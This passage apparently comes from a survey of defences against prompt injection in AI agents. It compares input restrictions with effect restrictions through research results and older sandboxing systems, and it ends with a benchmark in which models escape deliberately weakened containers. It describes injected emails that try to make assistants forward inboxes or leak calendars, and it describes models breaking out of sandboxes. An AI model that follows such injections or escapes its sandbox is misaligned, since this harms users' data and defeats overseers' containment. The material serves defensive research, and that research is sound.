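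- floating-point numbers, which can have decimals
- booleans, meaning true or false
- choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance

None of these can contain a sentence written by the attacker. The quarantined model can return several values together in a record called a handoff, whose fields the developer defines. Lists in a handoff have a maximum length, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

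Suppose Alice asks her agent to arrange a meeting with Bob.

1. The privileged agent has access to Alice's calendar, and it emails Bob to ask for a meeting.
2. Bob replies. The quarantined model reads his email and fills in the handoff with the times he suggests, each chosen from a fixed list of one-hour slots. It stores a description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged agent cannot open.
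3. The privileged agent compares the slots with Alice's calendar. It either enters the meeting or proposes other times.
4. If it proposes other times, a separate model that is isolated from the quarantined one writes the email.

If Bob's email also demands a copy of Alice's calendar, the handoff has no field for passing on that demand.

Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping agent and an agent that fixes bugs. The shopping agent has to judge products partly by their reviews, which strangers write. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on both how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews.

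The bug-fixing agent needs a larger handoff. The quarantined part reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. A planner that has not seen the report uses this handoff to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one plan and returns only its number. The privileged agent then carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

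| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, with handoff | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no utility, because scores and time slots were all the information they needed. The bug-fixing agent solved 81 of 180 problems instead of 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the handoff leaving out the written explanation, which is important in real bug reports.

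The three attacks were fixed texts, as in many other tests, but the zero results here depend less on the attacks' wording because no wording reaches the privileged agent through the handoff. False values can still reach it. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 possible combinations, so each review can carry about 7 bits of the attacker's choosing. A single fake review has little effect on the median of many, but a product with mostly fake reviews will look good. A false bug report could direct the bug-fixing agent to a working password check and describe its condition as wrong. The agent might then weaken the check without reading any instruction from the attacker. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent deception, and they did not test such attacks.

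The guarantee also depends on which text the developer treats as untrusted. The privileged shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page, including the description. If a dishonest seller can write that description, they can put an injection there instead of in a review.

The bug-fixing design also needs an effect limit. Its quarantined part is a modified coding agent that explores the code with shell commands, so an injection could make it run harmful ones. Restricting the handoff alone would not protect the computer that runs the quarantined part, so Jacob and colleagues run their agents in isolated containers. They also give the privileged agent a fresh copy of the code.

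### A formal language for messages between agents

Agents that work together may need to agree on new kinds of message while they are running. *CBCL* (O'Connor, LangSec Workshop 2026) presents the Common Business Communication Language, which lets them do this without making their messages harder to check.

A CBCL message is a list in brackets, such as `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. CBCL has eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. An agent can define further types in a "dialect" and send the definition to others as an ordinary message. For example, a logistics dialect might define `track-shipment` as an abbreviation for a longer `tell` message to a tracking service.

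All messages belong to a deterministic context-free language. A parser with a stack can read such a language from left to right without guessing between interpretations. Every such language has an unambiguous grammar, so two correct parsers for that grammar agree on the structure of every message, as LangSec requires.

Before installing a dialect, an agent checks three rules:

- No definition may refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.
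- The dialect must declare limits on nesting, size and checking time that stay within fixed maximums. An expanded message, for instance, may have at most 8,192 characters.
- The dialect may not redefine any of the eight core types.

O'Connor proved 176 theorems about this design in Lean 4, a proof checker. They show that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the messages that the grammar allows. They also show that the checks detect every circular definition and that, if each dialect has its own name, installing a new dialect that passes the checks keeps the whole language deterministic context-free. The proofs apply to the Lean version and to a parser generated from it. O'Connor wrote the faster version for practical use separately in Rust and tested it against the verified parser.

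He also tried hostile inputs, such as a definition that expands into itself, an attempt to redefine `tell` and a message with excessive nesting. The software rejected all of them. These inputs were attacks on the parser and the code that expands definitions. O'Connor did not connect a language model to CBCL, and he did not measure how often injections succeed or how many tasks agents can complete with it.

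CBCL tightly restricts the form of a message, but the text in quotation marks can say anything, and that text matters most for prompt injection. "The meeting is at 3pm" could be replaced with an instruction to forward Alice's inbox, and the message would still be valid. O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses the parser-level weakness behind prompt injection, because a parser never confuses a dialect definition with the content of a message. But if a language model then reads the content, it can still follow an instruction there.

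### Closing the text fields

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) address these text fields in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. In their system, a user's assistant negotiates with agents that belong to other companies, such as a travel agency. A language model converts each incoming message into a record with a fixed set of fields, such as room type and price per night. Ordinary code then checks every value and removes whatever the format does not allow, even if an injection has misled the model. A few fields, such as hotel names, have to contain text, so the code replaces each name with a label like "hotel_3". The assistant therefore never sees an instruction hidden in a hotel's name.

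A separate component limits the private data that the assistant holds, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". Abdelnabi and colleagues tested each component alone and both together, with GPT-5 as the assistant in a travel-planning task. They used security attacks to try to manipulate the assistant's choices or make it take unauthorised actions, and privacy attacks to try to get unnecessary personal data out of it.

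| Protection | Successful security attacks | Successful privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| Less private data | 30.8% | 29.3% |
| Converted messages | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Both | 3.3% | 7.8% |

Converting the messages stopped nearly all the security attacks without any rule about the assistant's tools. The slightly higher figure for both components together is probably due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The assistant covered about as much of each task as before, between 94% and 99% in every configuration. A language model judged all these outcomes against prepared criteria.

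Across all the domains and models tested, about three quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded against the full system offered something valid that the user did not want, such as additional insurance. A dishonest company can also enter a false price in the price field. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the conversion may even make a fake offer harder to spot, because it removes pushy wording that might have raised suspicion. They expect the method to work less well for open-ended tasks such as writing code, which would need many more text fields.

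### The OpenClaw comparison

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a restricted format and a separation of tools against the same attacks. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao tried 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the contest's first phase on a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini. Of these, 649 (2.8%) succeeded, and Cheng and Tsao used those for the comparison.

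Their defence divides the work between two agents. The reader sees the raw email and writes a summary, but cannot send anything. The actor can send email, but sees only the summary. In the full version, the summary is a JSON record with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. Cheng and Tsao also tested each half of the defence without the other:

| Configuration | Reads the raw email | Can send email | Successful attacks |
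|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Single agent | Single agent | 649 (100%) |
| JSON formatting only | Single agent | Single agent | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents only | Reader | Actor | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents and JSON | Reader | Actor | 0 (0%) |

Cheng and Tsao conclude that isolating the agents matters most and that the JSON format only adds to it. Their experiment doesn't really compare limiting an agent's actions with limiting its input, so it isn't strong evidence that limiting actions works better.

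In the JSON-only configuration, the agent that can send email still reads the raw email. The JSON format applies to the summary the agent writes, so the injection reaches the model that chooses the actions before the format has any effect. Even if one agent passed this JSON record to another, it would limit the second agent's input only weakly, because the body summary and action items are free text. A program searched the records for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and typical attack phrases, but it logged what it found without blocking anything.

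The two-agent configuration is more than an effect limit, because it takes the sending tool away from the reader and also keeps the raw email from the actor. The actor can still send email to anyone, and two attacks succeeded even though the reader could not send anything itself. The other 647 failed either because the reader's summary passed on no usable instruction or because the actor did not follow it. Cheng and Tsao did not try a pure effect limit, in which one agent would read the raw email and a monitor would restrict the recipients.

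In the full version, the logging program found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries (about 413 of 649), yet the actor never carried out the attacker's goal. The contestants had written their attacks for a different system and could not have known that an actor would read a field for action items. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks adapted to their design, and they acknowledge that the design would become weaker if attackers learned to put usable instructions into the JSON fields.

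The figure for the undefended agent is 100% because the test included only attacks that had already succeeded against it. Language models often respond differently to the same text, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed if repeated without any defence. Cheng and Tsao report no such repeat run, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 14.18% came from the formatting. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to show that JSON improves on separation. If the true rate were 0.31% in both configurations, a test of 649 independent attacks would still produce no successes about 13% of the time.

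Cheng and Tsao report no utility figures. In their benchmark, the assistant's job is to summarise emails or answer questions about them, so an actor that never sends anything gets a perfect security score. The results therefore don't show whether the two agents could still answer a colleague's question by email, which would require the actor to have accurate information and be able to send email.

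The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for this summarising task, separating the reader from the sending tool and giving the actor only a summary stopped nearly all attacks that were not designed against this setup.

### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

The AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues include defences of both kinds, with GPT-4o as the agent. The tool filter uses a language model to select the tools a task needs, and the agent cannot use any others. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from the agent's tool calls. The figures for CaMeL, which fixes the program's steps in advance, come from its developers' own tests.

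| Defence | What it restricts | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Sanitizer | Text the agent reads | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Tool filter | Tools the agent may use | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | Data in tool calls | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| CaMeL | Steps and data flow | 53.6% | 0.0% |

In this comparison, a limit on what the agent reads did better than two limits on what it does, and it matched CaMeL's security with much less loss of utility. But this ranking covers only AgentDojo's standard attacks. The Sanitizer let through 30.0% of attacks when the attacker adapted to it, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not run the same adaptive attacks against the tool filter or CaMeL. If a tool filter selects the tools before the agent reads anything untrusted, an attacker's wording of an email would not change the selection, but the filter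 would not stop attacks that need only the selected tools.

Some differences between defences may come from the benchmarks. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the injection. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected this and some overly strict scoring rules, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

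ASB, the other benchmark in the Progent experiments, gives the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent did not select them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against an undefended agent dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%. Progent's improvement on ASB may therefore come partly from blocking tools that no injection had persuaded the agent to choose.

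### An experiment that could settle the comparison

A fair comparison would vary the two kinds of limit independently. For an email assistant, it could use six configurations:

| What the acting model reads | May email anyone | May email only people Alice has approved |
|---|---|---|
| The raw email | No defence | Effect limit alone |
| A free-text summary | Weak input limit alone | Weak input limit and effect limit |
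| Numbers and fixed choices | Strict input limit alone | Strict input limit and effect limit |

Cheng and Tsao's two-agent configurations both belong in the left cell of the middle row. All six cells should use the same model and tasks, and every test, including those without a defence, should run several times. Some tasks should need only a date or a number, as in the calendar study. Others should require a written reply, and a few should ask the agent to do what a colleague's email says, because in those tasks the text legitimately determines the action.

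The attackers should know each design and have equal time and computing power to adapt to each one. Because even a determined attacker may overlook a weakness, the researchers should also run a worst-case test, in which the attacker would choose every value in the handoff under the strict input limit and completely control the acting model under the effect limit.

For each cell, the researchers would count forbidden actions, leaked secrets, tasks that ended with a wrong result, and tasks completed with and without an attack. Part of the outcome is predictable. If the monitor is correct and covers every way of sending email, an attacker who controls the model cannot email a stranger, but can send an approved colleague a false message or a secret meant for someone else. With the strict input limit, the attacker cannot dictate a message but can supply a false date. The agent will probably also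 fail at many tasks that depend on the wording of an email.

The experiment would measure these remaining losses. Effect limits could replace input limits for a given task if the agent with only the effect limit did no more harm under attack than the agent with both limits, and completed at least as much of its work.

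## Older software that runs untrusted programs

Software engineers had to choose between restricting inputs and restricting effects long before AI agents existed. Web pages, documents sent to printers and many other files can contain programs written by strangers, and some systems have run such programs for decades. Their history is less controlled than an experiment, but it involved real attackers who had years to adapt to each defence.

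| System | What it accepts from strangers | What its designers restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Programs in JavaScript | Effects: which operations and data a page's code can use |
| Ghostscript | Documents in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages | Effects: access to files and commands |
| Ethereum | Programs that hold and transfer money | Effects: how long a program may run and which records it may change |
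| Bitcoin | Short scripts that say who may spend a payment | Input: scripts cannot contain loops |
| SQL database | Text typed into web forms | Input: the text cannot become part of a command |
| safetensors | Files containing AI models | Input: only numbers and their descriptions |
| eBPF | Programs that run inside the Linux kernel | Both |

### JavaScript in the browser

JavaScript is Turing-complete, so a designer who followed LANGSEC would keep it out of web pages. Browsers run it anyway and limit what it can do. A page's code cannot read another website's private data or freely read files on the user's disk.

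*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that around 2009 many browsers began to handle web pages in separate processes with few privileges. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. If a hostile page exploited a bug and took over its process, it still could not install malware. But pages from different sites often shared a process, and only the browser's own checks inside that process kept them from reading each other's data.

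Spectre, a type of attack disclosed in 2018, gets around such checks even if they contain no mistakes. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still affects how quickly later operations run. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes practical ways to read a program's memory from these timing differences.

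Chrome's engineers first tried to defend the shared process by changing how the browser translates JavaScript for the processor. They also withdrew some precise clocks, because an attacker needs a clock to measure the traces. But Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* notes that it is difficult to list all the clocks a web page can use, much as Lampson found with covert channels. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) showed how to amplify a tiny timing difference until a coarse clock can detect it. The paper concluded that no known software remedy fully prevents untrusted code from reading all the memory of its own process.

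Chrome therefore gave each site its own process, a design called Site Isolation. A hostile page can still read everything in its process, but most private data from other sites is no longer there. The implementation took almost 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues found that it increased memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. Site Isolation also let the browser offer more to untrusted code, and Google (2018) announced plans to bring back precise clocks on desktop computers.

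The protection is incomplete because pages may embed images and scripts from other sites, which still enter the page's process. The design also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart, and *Spectre Attacks* lists process separation among the mechanisms whose assumptions had failed.

Telling an agent not to reveal a password resembles putting a check inside the shared process. Keeping the password out of the model's context is much safer, and resembles Site Isolation. Under Chromium's guidance on consent, the trusted part of the browser has to register the user's click, because a hostile page that controls its own process can forge one. If Alice has to approve a message, the request for approval should likewise come from software that the agent cannot control.

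### PostScript and Ghostscript

Adobe developed PostScript in 1982 to describe pages for printing, but it is also a full programming language, with commands for reading, writing and deleting files. Liddell (2019) points out in *Security Hardening Ghostscript* that people who would never run a stranger's script will open a stranger's PostScript file. His company, Artifex, develops Ghostscript, a widely used program for displaying and converting PostScript files. Ghostscript has a restricted mode that is supposed to block dangerous operations.

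This mode has failed repeatedly. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that a document could run commands on the reader's computer despite the restrictions. It urged users to install a fix and make the restricted mode the default. Some conversion tools then stopped working because they needed the blocked file operations.

More than two decades later, CERT/CC's *Ghostscript contains multiple -dSAFER sandbox bypass vulnerabilities* (2018) again warned that hostile documents could run commands. The flaws also affected software that used Ghostscript internally, such as the image program ImageMagick. No fix was available when CERT-EU, which advises EU institutions, published its *Security Advisory 2018-023* (2018). Because the effect limit had failed, administrators' only workaround was an input limit: they had to stop processing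 PostScript and some related formats.

Liddell blames an early decision to build the restrictions into the PostScript interpreter and keep their settings in the same kind of storage that documents used. That design violated Schneider's isolation requirement, under which a program must not be able to change its monitor's state. In 2019, Artifex moved the checks to the layer where Ghostscript requests files from the operating system. The list of permitted files is now in memory that PostScript programs cannot access, and nothing can switch the checks off once they are active. The old mode had also restricted a command for configuring printers, which made some legitimate print jobs fail. The new checks allowed Artifex to lift that restriction.

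The redesigned mode has been the default since version 9.50, according to Ghostscript's *PostScript Language*. However, Paganini (2024) reported in *Critical Ghostscript flaw exploited in the wild. Patch it now!* that attackers were using a new flaw to escape the restrictions and run commands. The flaw was in the code for one output device, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Exploiting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Ghostscript*. File checks inside a large program can be bypassed through a flaw elsewhere in that program, so a second sandbox around the whole process would be a sensible precaution.

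Other companies have dropped support for PostScript in some products. TidBITS's *Preview in Ventura Drops Support for PostScript and Encapsulated PostScript Files* (2022) reports that Microsoft turned off a variant of PostScript in Office for Windows in 2017 because of vulnerabilities. Apple removed PostScript from its document viewer in 2022 without giving a reason. AppleInsider's *Sonoma puts the last nail in the coffin for PostScript on macOS* describes this as one of several steps over a number of years. PostScript's decline suggests that, at least once few people need a format, LANGSEC is too pessimistic in warning that backward compatibility keeps excessive computing power in it forever. Browser makers cannot drop JavaScript, because most of the web depends on it.

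### Ethereum and Bitcoin

On Ethereum, a public network launched in 2015, anyone can publish a program, called a contract, that holds and transfers a digital currency, ether. Contracts may contain loops, so no algorithm can tell in general whether a contract would ever finish. The network therefore charges a fee, called gas, for every instruction, and whoever starts a contract sets the most gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the network stops the contract and reverses the changes it made during that run. A contract cannot directly change another contract's records.

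In the spring of 2016, investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a contract. In June, someone withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million and far more than their own share. The metering worked correctly, and the contract's code permitted every step, although its developers had never meant investors to take each other's money. In July, most of the network adopted a special rule change to return the ether. A minority objected and continued with the old records as a separate currency.

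A limit on computation therefore gave no protection against a harmful transfer. An agent that is allowed to make payments but limited to 20 tool calls has the same weakness, because a single call can empty an account.

Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses a much weaker language. Each payment carries a short script that sets what the recipient must present to spend the money, usually a digital signature. Scripts have no loops, so each one finishes in a limited number of steps. They also cannot open files, contact websites or start other programs, and only determine whether someone may spend the payment. In 2010, Bitcoin's creator disabled several of the language's instructions after people found bugs.

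The drawback of Bitcoin's limited scripting language is that it cannot express a fund with shares and votes like The DAO. Ethereum's founders wanted a more powerful language to make such contracts possible. Limiting the language also does not guarantee that a script does what its author intended. If someone writes a script that lets the wrong person spend the money, the network will still carry it out.

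### SQL with prepared statements

Suppose a shop's website lets staff search for customers by name. An older program might paste whatever they type into the text of an SQL query, which makes SQL injection possible. Prepared statements prevent this in three steps:

1. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database works out the structure of the query before it receives any name.
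3. The program sends the typed text separately, and the database only compares it with the names in its records.

The website can still accept any text, including a name such as O'Brien, whose apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. The input limit applies further inside the system, where it keeps all typed text from reaching the component that interprets commands.

This remedy worked well. David C writes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. But many websites went unprotected for years, and safer methods became standard only after about a decade of break-ins. Prepared statements also leave the programmer to decide who may search for what. A website that lets any visitor look up any customer can leak every record through valid queries.

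### Model files: pickle and safetensors

Many developers save AI models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and loading the file runs those instructions. Pickle has no loops or branches, but its instructions can call ordinary Python functions, including those that run commands on the computer. A pickle file can therefore perform any complicated computation through the functions it calls. Removing loops made Bitcoin's scripts predictable because those scripts also couldn't call outside programs.

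Python's documentation tells users never to load pickle files from untrusted sources. People load them anyway, partly because model-sharing sites host so many. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites figures showing that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Hugging Face runs several scanners that try to warn users of malicious files.

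A scanner has to interpret a file exactly as the loading software will. Pickle has no official specification, only three implementations that come with Python. Two of them load files, and the third lists a file's instructions without running them. All the public scanners that Applegate and Kellas know of rely on the third. If that implementation stops with an error on a file that the other two load normally, the scanner may miss whatever the file does.

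PickleFuzzer searches for such disagreements automatically. It generates small random pickle programs, by default with up to 20 instructions, and runs each one through all three implementations. It then checks whether only some of them report an error, and whether the two loading implementations end up with different data in memory.

A one-week run found 13 discrepancies, all within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with much larger inputs found one more. Applegate and Kellas judged that four of the 14 could defeat scanners. They demonstrated this with a file that passed a scanner without a warning and ran a forbidden command when loaded. They reported their findings to Python's maintainers, who have released six fixes so far.

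There were probably more discrepancies to find. A researcher who spent about 60 hours comparing the implementations by hand also found 14, including four that PickleFuzzer had not found. Fixing every discrepancy would make the implementations agree, but the scanner would still have to identify which instructions are dangerous. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026) recorded that another scanner had rated dangerous files "likely safe" because its list of forbidden modules was missing three.

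Restricting which functions a pickle file may call is an effect limit, and it has often failed too. Applegate and Kellas cite a study in which 25% of the projects examined had insecure loading code of their own. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues) describes pickle's weaknesses as widely recognised but unresolved.

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a replacement. A safetensors file begins with a JSON header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. A loader checks the header and copies the numbers into memory, so the file has no instructions for a scanner to interpret. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but a correct loader is much easier to write because the format is simple.

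A model also needs code that tells the computer how to use its numbers. Safetensors files cannot contain code, so users have to get it elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. The format also doesn't restrict how the model behaves. Someone who trains a model to give harmful answers can save it as a valid safetensors file, just as someone can use an email to put a false date into one of Jacob and colleagues' handoffs.

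### eBPF: limits on programs and effects

With eBPF, users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. These programs can, for example, measure performance or filter network traffic. A bad program in the kernel could crash the computer or read any of its memory, so Linux restricts eBPF programs in two ways.

Before a program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use only permitted memory. Until 2019, the verifier rejected all loops. Newer versions accept a loop if they can work out a limit on how many times it repeats. Like the checkers that Hamlen and colleagues describe, the verifier also rejects some harmless programs, so developers sometimes have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

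The kernel also lets each eBPF program call only a fixed set of functions, which depends on the program's purpose. For example, a program that filters network traffic can discard a packet, but the kernel gives it no function for deleting a file.

The limit on functions depends on the verifier. An accepted program runs inside the kernel, so if the verifier wrongly lets it write to forbidden memory, the restricted set of functions does not contain the damage. Researchers have found several such errors, some of which let an ordinary user take over the machine. Partly because of these errors and partly because of Spectre, major versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. This adds another input limit, based on who supplies the program.

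Two limits on an agent back each other up only if no single mistake can defeat both. A checker for generated code combined with a sandbox in a separate process comes closer to this than a checker alone, provided the sandbox does not depend on the checker being right.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a simple rule for code that handles data from the internet. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the project added it to its documentation in 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to have at most two of these properties:

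- **Untrustworthy input.** The input has a complicated format or comes from a source that nobody has verified.
- **An unsafe implementation language.** In languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let an input corrupt the program's memory and take control of it.
- **High privilege.** The code can, for example, do everything the user's account can do.

Developers can satisfy the rule by writing the code in a safer language such as Rust or by running it in a sandbox. They can also accept complicated input from a company they trust, if cryptography proves where it came from. The rule mainly targets memory errors. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously of this kind.

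The documentation also describes a way to combine an input limit with an effect limit. PNG, a common image format, is complicated, and software for reading it has had dangerous bugs. In Chromium, a sandboxed process can convert the image into a plain grid of pixels and pass only the grid to a more privileged process. If an attacker uses a malicious image to take over the sandboxed process, that process can still send only data in the simple format. The privileged process needs only a simple parser, which is less likely to contain an exploitable mistake.

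Jacob and colleagues' handoff works in the same way, with a quarantined model in place of the sandboxed process. Neither method can establish that the content is true. A valid grid of pixels can display a forged bank statement, and the Chromium project warns that data from an untrustworthy source remains untrustworthy after parsing.

Chromium does not fully follow its own rule. Its documentation lists the networking process on Windows as a known violation, because that process is written in C++, handles untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The project prioritizes preventing new violations while it gradually removes the old ones.

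### Meta's rule for agents

A developer can replace C++ with Rust, but no language model is yet immune to prompt injection. If every model counts as an unsafe implementation language, Chromium's rule would let an agent have either untrustworthy input or high privilege, but not both, which would exclude most useful assistants.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which is based partly on Chromium's rule, is more permissive. It in effect divides privilege into two properties and allows an agent at most two of the following three in one session:

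- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. The properties closely resemble the lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes that leak nothing, such as deleting Alice's mailbox.

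In Meta's example, a stranger instructs an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The assistant could process only emails from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without private data, which removes B. It could send emails only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft, which restricts C. Only the first option limits the input. The second makes the assistant useless for managing a real inbox, so most people would probably want the third.

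But the third option restricts C without removing it, so its security depends on how tight the restriction is. Meta also describes a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. It may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it builds itself. This prevents the assistant from writing an account number into an address, but it can still leak information through its choice of permitted pages, as in the bookshop example.

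An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it could research a topic on the open web, then gain access to internal systems and permanently lose the ability to communicate. This resembles Dongol's fence, except that the trigger is access to private data. This protection would fail if the agent could still load an image from an attacker's website when displaying its answer.

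Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no tests. It does not claim that the rule covers spam, the agent's mistakes or false statements in its answers. It acknowledges that users may approve warnings without thinking, and that asking for approval hardly suits an agent that works in the background. Meta hopes that other AI agents may eventually supervise such work. Unless those agents are much harder to mislead, this would replace a dependable check with another target for prompt injection.

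### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Prepared statements work because databases separate commands from values. Language models do not make this separation, so David C describes filters, special training and markings around untrusted text as attempts to impose it.

He suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that, unlike Hardy's compiler, cannot be repaired. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If that is unacceptable and nothing outside the model prevents it, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

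David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person may do. After reading a stranger's email, Alice's assistant could do only what the stranger could already do. This would protect her mailbox, but the assistant could not use her private notes to answer the stranger's question, even if she asked it to.

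An agent's closest equivalent to a prepared statement is a plan that it fixes before reading anything untrusted. The plan corresponds to the query, and the email can only fill in values. Software outside the model enforces this separation, which the model cannot do itself. Databases lost almost no useful function by separating the two, because a shop never needs a customer's name to decide which query to run. But Alice may well want her assistant to read a colleague's email and do what the colleague asks, and a fixed plan prevents that.

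David C fears that AI agents will repeat the history of SQL injection, with companies adding language models to most of their applications before dealing with the risk. The situation may be worse this time, because SQL injection had a nearly complete remedy that website owners could adopt once they took the problem seriously.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The attackers in these cases were people outside the system, who had to find a mistake in a browser or document viewer and write a program that exploited it. An ordinary web page or PostScript file did not look for ways around its restrictions. An agent chooses its own steps, so if a monitor refuses one action, the agent may try another that neither its user nor an attacker planned. Decades of experience with browsers therefore provide little evidence of how well a sandbox would contain an agent.

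Agents also start with more authority. A web page's code has no access to Alice's email unless she or a bug provides it, but her assistant needs that access to be useful. An attacker who misleads the assistant can therefore often do harm without escaping the sandbox.

The older systems also had operations that engineers could specify exactly. Ghostscript had to determine whether a document may open a particular file, and a Bitcoin script only has to return yes or no. Browsers offer web pages a very large number of operations, but even these have detailed standards. The command "send an email" is just as easy to specify, but whether Alice's assistant should send a particular email depends on what she wants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that, in companies, a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions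 the agent is authorised to take there.

The DAO is the older case most similar to an agent in this respect. The network could verify that each withdrawal followed the contract's code, but not that the investors would have agreed to it. The investors got their money back because most of the network's participants agreed to rewrite a shared record. There is no similar way to undo the disclosure if an agent emails a secret to a stranger.

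## Agents in use: sandbox tests, incidents and adoption

There was little direct evidence of how well sandboxes contain agents until 2026, when a benchmark appeared and agents acted far outside their tasks in several incidents.

Many agents run their commands in containers. A container gives programs their own files, processes and network connections, but they share a kernel with the host, the machine they run on, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can expose the host. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a separate program, the hypervisor, isolates it from the host.

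### Breaking out of a container on request

SandboxEscapeBench is a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, in which a model has to get out of a container. Each scenario contains a known weakness, deliberately added. Eight of the weaknesses are in the software that runs containers or in its settings, six in the kernel, and four in software that manages groups of containers.

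The model had a command line inside the container and was asked to read a file on the host. It was not told which weakness to look for. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox.

Security experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to escape. Scenarios at levels 1 and 2 take less than half an hour and include common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. Large models usually escaped from these. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model succeeded at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

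These results were out of date within about two months. When Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than five months earlier, had succeeded in about half of its attempts (the paper gives both 49% and 56%). Part of the improvement may come from the newer models' larger budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, up from 2.5 million, because success rates generally rose with budget. However, in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's own attacks.

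The benchmark doesn't show how often agents would escape from a well-configured container under supervision, because every scenario had a deliberate weakness and nobody was monitoring the agents. It also leaves out attacks on the hypervisor. But good configuration is difficult. During development, models found four escape routes that Marchand and colleagues had not intended, two of them through default login credentials in the virtual machine. The paper recommends against relying on Docker, a widely used container system, alone. It cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

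A model's failure to escape is also weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than the older GPT-5 (27% versus 50%), but in 92.3% of its failed attempts it stopped before using all its tokens, which Opus 4.5 never did.

### Harm without an escape

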